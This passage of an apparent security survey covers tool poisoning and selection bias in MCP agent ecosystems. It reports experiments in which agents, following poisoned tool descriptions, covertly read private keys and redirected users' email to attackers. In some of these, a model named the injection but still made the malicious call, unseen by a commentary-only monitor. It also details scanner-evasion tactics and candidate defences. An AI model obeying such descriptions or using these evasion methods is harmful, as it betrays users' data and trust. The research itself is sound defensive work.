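|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The suffix did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, all from 2025 or earlier. This casts some doubt on the idea that biasing tool selection takes skill. The ToolTweak figures also slightly overstate the attack's performance, because each is the best of the ten rounds.

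Small details of presentation also affected which tool was selected. Two identical tools whose names ended in "1" and "2" were selected at very different rates. Qwen2.5 strongly preferred whichever tool came first in the list, so Sneh and colleagues shuffled the order in their tests. A similar preference for the first tool may explain the 100% rates in the misbinding experiment.

Marketing is hard to distinguish from an attack. A provider may call its converter the most reliable one available, as vendors have always done, and the tool may work well. Its rivals lose revenue, and the user may get a slightly worse service. If the code behind the tool is malicious, the same wording becomes a security problem, even though the tool's definition looks no different.

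### Why injection defences miss biased descriptions

Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker against StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training a model to resist prompt injection. StruQ separates the trusted prompt from the accompanying data and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to injected text so that it prefers the safe response. On MetaTool, the attack still succeeded in 99.71% of trials under StruQ and 96.71% under SecAlign. On ToolBench, the rates were 92.71% and 90.43%.

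The attack works because the manipulated description reads like a description of a suitable tool. StruQ trains a model to ignore commands that appear in data, but the model still has to weigh tool descriptions in order to choose a tool.

Automatic detectors had the same difficulty. Known-answer detection places a simple instruction before the suspect text and checks whether a model still carries it out. It missed every malicious document, since none contained a competing task. Perplexity detectors flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The most sensitive version, which examines short stretches of text, caught one of seven documents from the gradient-free attack on MetaTool and none on ToolBench. These results are only a rough indication of the detectors' accuracy, because there were only seven documents per collection.

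A rule in the system prompt telling the agent to reject suspicious tools reduced the success rate of Attractive Metadata Attack by at most 6.6 percentage points when the attacker knew the field. The rule helped more against attackers without that knowledge, with a drop of 22.3 points for Gemma 3. Rewriting the user's request to remove injected content barely helped, because the manipulation was in the tools' metadata.

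Paraphrasing is a more targeted defence. Sneh and colleagues had a model rewrite every tool description in neutral language before the agent saw it. This cut the fixed suffix's share of selections on Grok 3 Mini from 89.4% to 22.7%, close to an even split. ToolTweak's share on GPT-OSS fell only from 73.6% to 63.3%, perhaps partly because the defence did not change the manipulated name.

### The same bias in skill registries

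Agents increasingly obtain skills as well as individual tools. A skill is a package of instructions, permissions and tool calls for a larger job, such as removing personal data from a file. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) collected 327 real skills from the public marketplace SkillsMP and used 177 with overlapping functions to test retrieval and selection. As with MCP tools, the model that chooses a skill sees its name, description and declared permissions, but not the workflow the skill will run.

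Crude keyword stuffing put a malicious skill in the top five for 12.27% of 440 requests. Optimising the text with a language model raised this to 37.73%. Publishing several optimised, reworded copies of the same skill put at least one in the top five for 91.82% of requests, and the copies took an average of 2.8 of the five places.

Once a malicious skill was on the shortlist, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it in 68 of 149 cases (45.64%) if its description contained fake ratings or endorsements, and in 105 of 385 cases (27.27%) if it made misleading claims, such as faster or purely local execution. When the description explicitly told the model to select the skill, the model did so in 9 of 192 cases (4.69%), well below the 20% expected from a random choice among five skills.

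The order changes if we count both reaching the shortlist and being chosen from it. Skills with misleading claims reached the shortlist far more often, so they captured about 24% of all 440 requests, compared with 15% for skills with fake recommendations. Badhe and colleagues tested only one model as the planner, and other models may weigh recommendations differently.

### Definitions that direct other tools

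The security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), which describes two experiments with the code editor Cursor. In one, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers, with an extra text argument in its schema. The tool's description told the model to read the user's MCP configuration file and private login key, put their contents in that argument and not mention doing so. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key.

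The other experiment added a trusted server with an email tool, and the arithmetic tool's description now contained a rule about outgoing mail. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent did not have to call the arithmetic tool, and its visible messages did not mention the change of recipient.

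*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provided the first large set of success rates for attacks that use poisoned tool definitions, based on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each test added a poisoned definition to a server's list and gave the agent an innocent request. Some definitions imitated a useful function, such as telling the time, and sent the agent to a different tool when the user asked for that function. Others stated a rule for a whole class of operations, such as reading a secret file before any other file operation. The rest changed an argument of a legitimate call, as in the email example. The paper reports 1,348 test cases in total, but its counts for the three types add up to 1,497.

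Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. These are older models, from 2025 or before.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the agent used a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because they considered such calls easier to notice. Their success rates therefore understate how often the poisoned tool's description misled the agent.

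Wang and colleagues also took instructions from older injection tests, which hide them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions, but almost none worked. They attribute this to timing. An agent receives a tool result while working on a task, but the model reads a description before it has anything to do, so a bare command doesn't tell it when to act. Their own poisoned definitions specified when each instruction applied and why. Results from ordinary prompt injection tests may therefore be a poor guide to tool poisoning.

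### Poisoned tools that never run

Most of the MCPTox cases are implicit, meaning that the poisoned tool's definition steers the agent towards another tool and the agent never calls the poisoned one. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of such definitions. One language model drafts the definition, another acts as the agent, and a third checks for malicious tools. For each practice request, a draft earns one point if the agent calls the intended legitimate tool and half a point if it calls the poisoned one. The draft loses half the maximum score if the detector flags it. The drafting model then receives the results and writes a new draft.

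On 548 MCPTox cases, this process raised the success rate against GPT-3.5-turbo from 48.2% with the original handwritten definitions to 84.2%. The rate rose from 44.8% to 78.4% against DeepSeek-V3 and from 59.5% to 82.9% against o1-mini. It increased by more than ten percentage points in eight of the twelve model settings. Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard, running on o1-mini, flagged 17.22% of the handwritten definitions but only 0.96% of the optimised ones. A different detection method caught 31.39% of the optimised definitions.

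Turning on reasoning mode made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable to the optimised attack. Its success rate rose from 28.8% to 69.9% for the 32B model and from 7.4% to 40.5% for the 8B model. A plausible explanation is that a model that works through the tool definitions step by step is more likely to detect a rule and apply it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Li and colleagues also report that vulnerability rises with capability, and link this to earlier findings that larger models do worse on some tasks. The evidence for this trend is mixed. The largest Qwen3 model (235B) was less vulnerable than the 32B model in both modes (45.3% and 16.5%). In MCPTox, the small models Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini were among the most vulnerable, at 70.2% and 61.8%. Within the Qwen3 family, reasoning mode has a clear effect,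 but size does not.

### The position in 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) report the most recent measurement in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, based on tests they ran in July 2026 and presented in November. They examined whether resistance comes from the model or from the framework, the software that developers use to connect a model to its tools. They tested eleven frameworks and, for comparison, OpenAI's bare programming interface. They combined each of these twelve configurations with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 trials.

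Every agent had access to two servers. The legitimate one offered five working tools for handling files and sending web requests, and the malicious one supplied the manipulated content. The researchers planted a secret file in the workspace, gave the agent a harmless request, and looked for calls that served the attack, such as reading the planted file or sending data to an address they controlled. The tools were executable, unlike those in MCPTox, and the researchers confirmed that their server received the secret in 12.1% of the successful attacks.

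After excluding errors and unsupported combinations, Shaikh and Montaruli recorded 2,113 successes in 9,215 trials, or 22.9%. A second full run differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The average conceals a very wide range between models:

| Model | Attack success (%) | Model | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 | GLM-5 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | Llama 4 Scout | 28.1 |
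| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 | Ministral 3 14B | 34.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 | Mistral Large 3 | 43.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6 | Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7 |

Claude Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.4% excludes trials that the provider's content filter blocked before the model produced any output. Counting all its errors as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but that would be less fair because a blocked request cannot leak a secret.

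The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B deserve more suspicion. DeepSeek-R1 fell for more than 60% of the attacks in MCPTox, and Gemma 3 was the model most susceptible to Attractive Metadata Attack when the attacker knew its field. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its task without an attack. A model that rarely completes a sequence of tool calls would look secure in this test, because it would also fail to carry out the attacker's instructions.

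### Why most frameworks scarcely differ

Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. They include the bare OpenAI interface, at 25.3%, which suggests that the other eight add almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli traced this to the code of the frameworks, all of which pass the provider's description to the model without checking its contents. The model therefore receives much the same text whichever framework is used.

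The averages hide some variation for individual models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate differed by 36.5 percentage points between the best and worst of these nine configurations, and the median spread across models was 10.2 points. The framework may therefore matter to a developer who has already chosen a model, though the pooled results give no reason to prefer one framework in general.

Pydantic AI's lower rate of 16.6% comes from a rule against duplicate tool names. Fourteen scenarios gave the malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one, and the framework refused to register the duplicate. The 250 trials this blocked were counted as resistance, although the model never saw the attack. Without them, the rate would be 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, in line with the other frameworks. For five other frameworks, the researchers' own test code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious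 definition when names collided. Some of those frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped one definition, so their measured rates may be a little high.

AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because the model still generated the outgoing call that the attack needed, but AG2's execution component rarely completed it. Most of the 37 successful attacks on AG2 only got as far as reading the planted file, and the researchers' server received nothing. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework, since connecting it to its tools differently could let the same calls through.

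The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, a framework in which the model writes Python code to use its tools. The framework presents each tool as a Python object with its description attached as documentation, whereas other frameworks use a structured definition. Shaikh and Montaruli think models' safety training carries over poorly to this format. That is plausible, but they did not test the format separately from the framework's other features, such as its minimal checking of tool calls.

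### Which attacks work

Ordinary instructions in a tool's description accounted for 1,460 of the 2,113 successful attacks, partly because 26 of the 45 scenarios used them. They worked in 27.2% of trials. Instructions in the annotations, which are supposed to hold hints about a tool's behaviour, worked in 24.3%, and an operator who reviews only descriptions would miss them.

Parameter binding attacks, which target the arguments of a call, had the highest success rate of any class, at 51.9%. Instructions hidden in invisible Unicode characters never worked. Each of these results comes from about 210 trials, roughly what one scenario produces across all the frameworks and models, so they are too narrow a basis for ranking whole classes of attack. Within the larger description class, instructions in Chinese or German that posed as compliance requirements succeeded in 66.0% of trials, which suggests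 that models are more vulnerable outside English.

The scenarios presented as using streaming, notifications or the registration of new tools during a session only mentioned these features in the text, and the test did not run the underlying mechanisms. The 3.8% success rate for dynamic registration, for example, therefore does not indicate what happens when a server actually adds a tool during a session.

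### How vendors answered

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of the MCP software kit responded to a report about changes to tools after approval by saying that the host's review of tool calls should provide the protection. LangChain rejected two reports. It said in response to one that its library is meant to pass on MCP information unchanged and is the wrong place for validation. The other report concerned a function that skipped checks on tool inputs, which LangChain considered intended behaviour.

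Microsoft responded that an attack on its AutoGen framework would require the attacker to already control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. Similarly, deepset expects users of its Haystack framework to vet an MCP server as they would any other outside service, though it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

The vendors have a reasonable argument for these answers. A general-purpose library cannot know which instructions a particular operator wants, and a filter that altered legitimate descriptions would break working tools. A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built rejected fewer than half of their scenarios, so the vendors were not ignoring an easy and complete solution. But their answers depend on someone else having examined the server, and the accounting firm's administrator may have only installed it.

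### How far better models help

Attacks succeeded in 14.5% of trials against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, but in less than 2% against each of the three newer Claude models. Opus 4.8 often cited the poisoned description when it refused. But newer models are not always safer. Twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think these differences most likely reflect each developer's investment in safety training, although they could not observe that investment directly.

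In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the tool description as a prompt injection but still made the malicious call. A monitor that read only the model's commentary would have classified those trials as safe.

The bigger limitation is that every model faced the same 45 scenarios, which derive from published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that newer models may have seen similar examples in training. A real attacker can also rewrite a failed description and try again. How much this helps varies by model. Li and colleagues' optimisation added 36 percentage points against GPT-3.5-turbo but less than two against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not test any Claude models, so their results cannot show how far an adaptive attacker would raise Fable 5's 0.4%, which was measured against a fixed set of known attacks.

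A model that resisted every injected instruction could still make biased choices between tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely obeyed a command to select a malicious skill, but it often accepted a fake recommendation for one. Claude Sonnet 5 succumbed to 1.9% of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks, but in the misbinding experiment it chose an exactly named tool with a false claim of authority in 26% of trials. Training can teach a model to refuse suspicious commands, but to discount a false endorsement the model would have to know that it is false, which it can't check from the tool definition.

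## Controls before a tool is chosen

A registry, an administrator and a client all handle a tool before its definition enters the model's context, and they have access to evidence that the definition doesn't contain. Each can check something about the accounting firm's converter at that stage.

### Admission to a registry

The official MCP Registry controls who can publish under a given name. Each server's name starts with a reversed web domain, as in `com.example/server`, or a GitHub account, as in `io.github.username/server`. According to Model Context Protocol, only the verified owner of that domain or account can publish under it. A stranger therefore can't list a server under a software company's domain.

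The stranger can still register a similar domain and prove control of it. Also, if the company gives up its domain or GitHub account, whoever takes it over may be able to publish under the old name. This is a realistic risk, because Li and Gao found abandoned GitHub names in MCP registries.

The official Model Context Protocol registry checks little else. Under its *moderation policy*, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and largely rely on package registries and downstream catalogues for closer inspection. A working converter with an exaggerated description would probably stay listed. Applications are meant to use the downstream catalogues rather than the official registry, so the firm's administrator needs to know which checks the chosen catalogue performs.

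### Provenance of the package

If the converter comes as a package that the firm runs itself, the administrator can check where the package came from in several established ways. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how well a publisher documents and protects its build process. The open-source project Sigstore lets publishers sign software with an identity they already have, such as an email account, and records the signatures in a public log. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program.

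| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code signature | the holder of a certain key signed exactly this file | whether the key belongs to the right company |
| SLSA provenance | which build system made the package, and from which source code | whether the source code is harmless |
| Sigstore signature | which account or build service signed the file, and when | whether that account is the right publisher |
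| Bill of materials | which components the publisher lists | whether the list is complete, and what the code does |

A signature check would detect whether someone had altered the company's package on its way to the firm. A bill of materials would help the administrator find out whether the converter contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. But the stranger with the second `convert_currency` can also pass these checks by signing the tool and truthfully documenting its build and components.

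Provenance also applies only to a file, so a valid signature on the published package does not prove that the provider's remote server runs that package.

None of this evidence shows that the description is honest. A signature that covers the description proves who signed the text, which may still be false. It may even make a false description more convincing. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked agents to choose between two software packages, one of whose descriptions made a false claim about the other package. Without a defence, the agents chose the package with the false claim in its description in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, they still did so in 69, and in 36 replies they cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. An operator should therefore use signatures in the client's rules for admitting tools and be wary of showing them to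 the model as reassurance.

### Connecting to the server

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current revision of the MCP specification on 28 July 2026. The revision's authorisation rules concern access tokens, the credentials a client uses to act for a user at a server. They build on OAuth, a widely used standard in which a separate authorisation server obtains the user's consent and issues the token.

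Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that supports authorisation and communicates over HTTP should follow its rules. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take credentials from its environment. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey that found no authentication on 40.55% of 7,973 remote MCP servers.

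Suppose the converter requires authorisation. The client contacts the converter's server without a token, and the server responds with the authorisation server's location. The client then fetches a document describing that authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject the document if the issuer named in it differs from the address the client used. The client must therefore reject a document from `attacker.example` that names `honest.example` as its issuer.

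Next, the client requests a token and must state the address of the MCP server it wants to use. The converter's server must refuse any token that the authorisation server issued for another server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to other services, so if the converter calls an exchange-rate service that needs a login, it must obtain a separate token for that service. The client must also use PKCE, which ties the login to a secret only the client knows, so someone who intercepts the authorisation code cannot exchange it for a token.

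The July revision strengthened the checks on the issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new rule against mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorisation server gets the client to send it a code or token from an honest server. Before redeeming a code, the client must now compare the issuer named in the response, if there is one, with the issuer it recorded earlier. The client must also store its credentials separately for each issuer and never reuse one issuer's credentials with another.

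The mix-up check still has a gap because authorisation servers are recommended, but not required, to include their name in responses. If a server omits its name and has not advertised that it will include it, the client proceeds anyway. According to the Model Context Protocol, a future revision is expected to make the name mandatory.

The revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, through which a client registers itself with an authorisation server. The preferred replacement gives each client a web address where the authorisation server can read information about the client. This helps identify clients, which is a different problem from identifying a tool's provider.

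These rules protect the firm's credentials, but they don't verify that the firm has connected to the right company. An MCP server specifies its own authorisation server, so the stranger can run both and pass every check. The firm would then have a properly issued token for the wrong converter. The audience rule limits the damage, because the stranger could not use that token at the real company's server.

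Permissions have a similar weakness. Clients should request only the permissions they need, but the server specifies which permissions an operation requires. Someone still has to question permissions that don't fit a tool's purpose, such as access to the firm's files for a currency converter.

### Keeping the provider attached to the tool

After connecting, the client receives the tool definitions and must track where each came from. With provider-bound identity, it stores each tool under its verified provider and its name, and uses both when it sends the call. The client can build the provider part from the address the administrator approved. The specification does not prescribe how to verify a server prefix, and a prefix is useless if the client ignores it when running the tool, as Cursor did.

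A prefix alone may not help the model much either. If the user asks it to convert a receipt to another currency, the request gives it no reason to prefer one company's prefix over another's. The client could instead apply a rule before the model chooses, such as offering only the approved company's tools for currency conversion. This rule would also exclude the kind of tool some models chose in the misbinding experiment, which had a different name and a false claim of authority.

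Rejecting duplicate names is a simpler control. It accounted for Pydantic AI's lower attack success rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but it cannot catch a variant such as `convert_currency_v1`. The framework stops with an error when names collide, so an attacker could also copy a name just to prevent an agent from starting. Prefixing instead makes the two names different and lets both tools in. A client could compare the names before adding prefixes and ask the administrator about any match.

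Mistaking a server's identity can also weaken later safeguards. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's maintainers describe how a client might automatically approve a trusted server's read-only tools but ask for confirmation before running destructive ones. If the client mistakes an untrusted server for a trusted one, a false read-only annotation could let a destructive tool run without confirmation.

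### Signed and versioned definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP that makes tool definitions verifiable. The provider signs the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions as one unit. Any change to these requires a new version and a new signature.

The client first checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. What happens next depends on the client's records:

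- If the tool is new to the client, the client asks the user to approve it.
- If the client has approved an earlier version, it asks the user to approve the new one.
- If the version number is the same but the content differs, the client logs possible tampering and asks for approval again.
- If the version is older than the approved one, the client logs a warning and applies the operator's policy on old versions.

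After approval, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the tool definition. A hash is a short code computed from the text. Changing even one letter produces a different code, so the client can detect later changes without relying on the server to announce them. None of the twelve configurations that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared a definition with an earlier copy.

The rule for a tool whose content changes while its version number stays the same seems too lenient. The signature has already been verified at that point, so the changed text came from someone who holds the provider's key. Either the provider broke the rule that versions never change, or somebody stole the key. Refusing the tool would be safer than asking the user, who probably can't tell which happened.

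The client must also have the right public key. If it accepted any key supplied with a tool, the stranger could sign the copied converter with their own key and pass the check. Bhatt and colleagues suggest distributing keys with the host application, through a trusted registry or through a public-key infrastructure, in which recognised authorities vouch for keys. In a version of ETDI based on OAuth, an identity provider vouches for tools, which makes keys easier to manage but gives that provider a good deal of power.

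A hash covers only the text the client includes when computing it. JSON Schema, the format for a tool's arguments and results, allows a schema to refer to material at another web address, so a provider could change that material without altering the approved definition. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids clients from fetching such references automatically, which prevents this attack unless an operator turns fetching on.

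ETDI doesn't verify that a tool's description is honest. If the converter's first definition contains a hidden instruction, the provider's signature will still be valid, and the user may approve the definition. ETDI can also include a hash of the server's interface, but the code behind that interface can change after approval without changing the hash.

### Layers of checks on a description

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that first verifies that nobody has altered a tool's description. A second language model then checks the description for suspicious content before the agent sees it. Lightweight guardrails apply when the agent tries to use a tool.

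The researchers built their own office tools, such as document search, email and file reading, and wrote a benign and a malicious description for each. The malicious descriptions differed only slightly from the benign ones. For example, one search tool's description added that the tool should prioritise detailed information about users. The tools' code stayed the same, so any effect came from the wording. The attacks included poisoned descriptions, descriptions that affected the use of other tools, and descriptions that changed after approval.

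Jamshidi and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 with eight ways of prompting the agent. Without the full defence, the agents made unsafe tool calls in up to 36% of trials. With all three layers, the rate fell to 15%, and the defence blocked 74% of attacks. An agent with that rate of unsafe calls is still not safe to leave unsupervised with a company's email.

The result also can't show how much the operator gains before the tool is chosen, because the guardrails act later. The integrity check should help mainly with descriptions that change after approval. A description that was malicious from the start would pass it, so the second model would have to catch it. Such models can miss a lot, as the o1-mini scanner did with Li, Wang and colleagues' optimised definitions.

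### Scanning for suspicious text

A scanner that matches fixed patterns costs less to run than a second language model and always gives the same result for the same input. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that checks for instruction patterns (a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters.

They ran the scanner on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public MCP servers. It rejected a scenario if it flagged any of the scenario's tool descriptions.

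| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Benign descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded content | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

Some of the 25 scenarios that got through carried their instructions outside the description, such as in a tool's result. Others phrased the instruction as a company policy, wrote it in another language or hid it in invisible characters. Missing instructions in other languages is more worrying than missing invisible characters, because attacks using invisible characters never worked in the main experiment. The encoding check missed the encoded attacks because it looked for Base64 and hexadecimal text, and the attacks used ROT13, a simple letter substitution.

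Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named a related tool for a good reason, such as an instruction to use a different file reader. These references are ordinary documentation, and a provider with many tools can hardly avoid them.

These error rates have a surprising consequence in a large registry, where most tools are harmless. If a share $\pi$ of tools is poisoned, the scanner detects a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the probability that an alarm is correct is

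$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tools are poisoned. The scanner would flag about 44 of them ($100 \times 0.444$) and about 713 of the 9,900 harmless ones ($9{,}900 \times 0.072$), so only about 6% of the 757 alarms would be correct. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 63 hours to find 44 poisoned tools, and the other 56 would remain in the registry.

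Dropping the checks on length and encoding would cut false alarms to about 475 with no loss of detection, since those checks caught nothing that the instruction check missed. Nearly 92% of alarms would still be wrong. The scanner makes more sense for the accounting firm, whose dozen tools would produce about one false alarm in total.

The 1% share of poisoned tools is an assumption, and the detection and false-alarm rates are uncertain. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote the 45 scenarios to cover many known techniques, so they are not a random sample of real attacks, and an attacker who knows the scanner's rules could rephrase a description until it passes. The detection rate also counts whole scenarios, which contain 95 descriptions in total, so the rate for a single description may be lower. The false-alarm rate, measured on 125 benign descriptions, has a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 13%, and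 the true uncertainty is greater because the descriptions come from only ten servers.

Shaikh and Montaruli also suggest a new protocol field that would mark text as description or instruction. The provider would presumably fill it in too, so it would help only when the client already trusts the provider.

### Who may make a claim about a tool

Scanners of this kind look for commands, and training methods such as StruQ and SecAlign teach models to resist them, so a false statement of fact can get past both. A registry usually can't determine whether a provider's claims are true, so checking every statement would be impractical. Louck and colleagues propose checking instead whether the provider is entitled to make the claim, a property they call standing.

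In the main example, an agent has to choose between the software packages `connreef` and `poolwarden`. The registry's data favour `connreef`, which has a release fourteen months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads. But the description of `poolwarden` falsely claims that `connreef` is no longer developed and that `poolwarden` is its successor. The agent installs `poolwarden`. The description contains no instruction, and its publisher used a genuine account.

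A claim is admissible if it meets either of two conditions:

$$\text{Admissible}(s,u,p,v) \iff s = u \ \text{ or } \ s \in \text{Authority}(p)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the party making the claim, $u$ is the subject of the claim, $p$ is the property it concerns and $v$ is the value it asserts. $\text{Authority}(p)$ is the set of parties that the platform allows to make claims about that property. The registry, for example, may declare any package obsolete. In the example, $s$ is `poolwarden`, $u$ is `connreef`, $p$ is its maintenance status and $v$ is that development has stopped. The claim fails because `poolwarden` is neither the subject nor an authority on the subject's maintenance status. The result doesn't depend on $v$, so the registry doesn't need to check whether the claim is true.

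The rule is a simple comparison, but a language model first has to extract the claims from ordinary prose. If the system finds an inadmissible claim about another option, it deletes the sentence and lets the agent choose again.

Louck and colleagues tested this on 72 pairs of packages and two agents, one running on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Without a defence, 131 of the 144 attacks succeeded. The defence stopped 130 of these. It also changed none of 348 honest choices, though the researchers tested those only on gpt-oss-120b. The one attack that still succeeded had a second sentence, in which the provider made a claim about its own package.

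In a separate test on honest text, the check flagged 6 of 645 pairs (0.9%). One flagged pair involved `neo-async`, whose description says it is faster than `async`. A strict registry would therefore remove some ordinary comparative advertising, which may be true and useful. Deletion can also remove too much text. In tests that removed every suspicious sentence the system found, the affected publishers kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions on average.

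Labelling every description as its publisher's own statement is a gentler control, but the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent often repeated the label and then relied on the claim. Adding a warning that nobody had checked statements about other packages reduced the successes to 51. Marking the specific sentence as one that must not determine the choice reduced them to 3. In those 3 cases, the agent mistook the note for an official warning about the honest package.

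The researchers also gave an attacker full knowledge of the check. The attacker produced 30 sentence templates, and 27 passed the check every time, mostly because they were vague. But these templates also lost nearly all their effect. The 29 templates that the researchers tested on an agent changed only 6 of 348 decisions (1.7%). A more persistent attacker might find better wording.

Some models need such a check much more than others. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never installed the attacker's package in 72 trials, while Claude Opus 5 installed it in 43. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and deleting the sentence reduced the success rate to 10.3%. The defence is less reliable on a wider range of models than the result of 130 out of 131 suggests.

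All these tests used software packages or product listings, so the method may need changes for MCP tools. One flagged package, `@size-limit/file`, had only mentioned its own parent package. The scanner's false alarms showed that MCP descriptions often refer to other tools from the same server, so the check would have to compare verified providers instead of tool names.

The rule also permits any claim that a provider makes about its own tool, so the stranger could still describe the converter as officially approved. The rule would not stop ToolHijacker, whose descriptions promote the attacker's tool without mentioning a competitor. It also would not stop a description that tells the agent which criteria to use, since that instruction makes no claim about any of the tools.

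## Behavioural drift: tools that change after approval

An administrator approves a tool in its current form, but the agent may use it for years. In that time, the provider of the accounting firm's currency converter will fix bugs, add currencies and perhaps move to new servers. Any change in what the tool does after approval is behavioural drift, and a rug pull is the deliberate, harmful kind. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a rug pull exploits the trust from the first approval, since people seldom re-examine a tool they have vetted.

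### Measuring drift against a baseline

To detect drift, an operator needs a record of how the tool behaved when it was approved. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, make this record by sending the tool a set of test calls at admission and storing the replies. Later they repeat the calls and calculate the average difference:

$$\Delta(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,d\big(c(f(x)),\ c(g(x))\big)\right]$$

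Here $f$ is the approved tool, $g$ is the tool today and $x$ is a test call drawn from the distribution $D$. The function $c$ removes details that ought to vary, such as timestamps, and $d$ scores the difference between two replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Some tools answer the same call differently within a few minutes, so for those the researchers count drift only when the difference exceeds the variation they saw at admission.

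This measure covers only the tool's replies. If the converter starts sending every amount to a second address but still returns the right number of euros, $\Delta$ stays at zero. A useful baseline would also record which addresses the tool contacts and which files it changes. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which proposes checking calls against stored declarations, acknowledges that its check would also let a call through if a tool labelled read-only began writing records.

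### Four kinds of change

An operator's chance of noticing a change depends on what the provider changed and where the code runs.

| What changes | Can the client observe it? | Would a hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description or schema | Yes, when it next fetches the tool list | Yes, a hash of the definition |
| Package on the firm's own machine | Not through MCP, but the operator can inspect the files | Yes, a hash of the package, but not of the definition |
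| Code on the provider's server | No, unless the replies change | No, because the operator has no file to hash |
| Dependency or upstream service | Only if the replies change, or by inspecting locally installed files | For a local dependency, only a hash that covers it; for a remote service, no |

Changing a tool's description after approval is a form of metadata manipulation, but this section covers it because the original approval still applies to the tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server that offers change notifications should send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. A dishonest provider can withhold the notification. The client may also be using a saved copy of the list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes the copy's stated lifetime as a hint, and the server may change its tools before that time runs out.

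Developers can avoid description drift by storing tool definitions in their own code. The software company Vercel offers a program that does this, so a definition changes only when a developer updates it. However, calls still go to the provider's live server, so the stored definitions do not protect against new code there.

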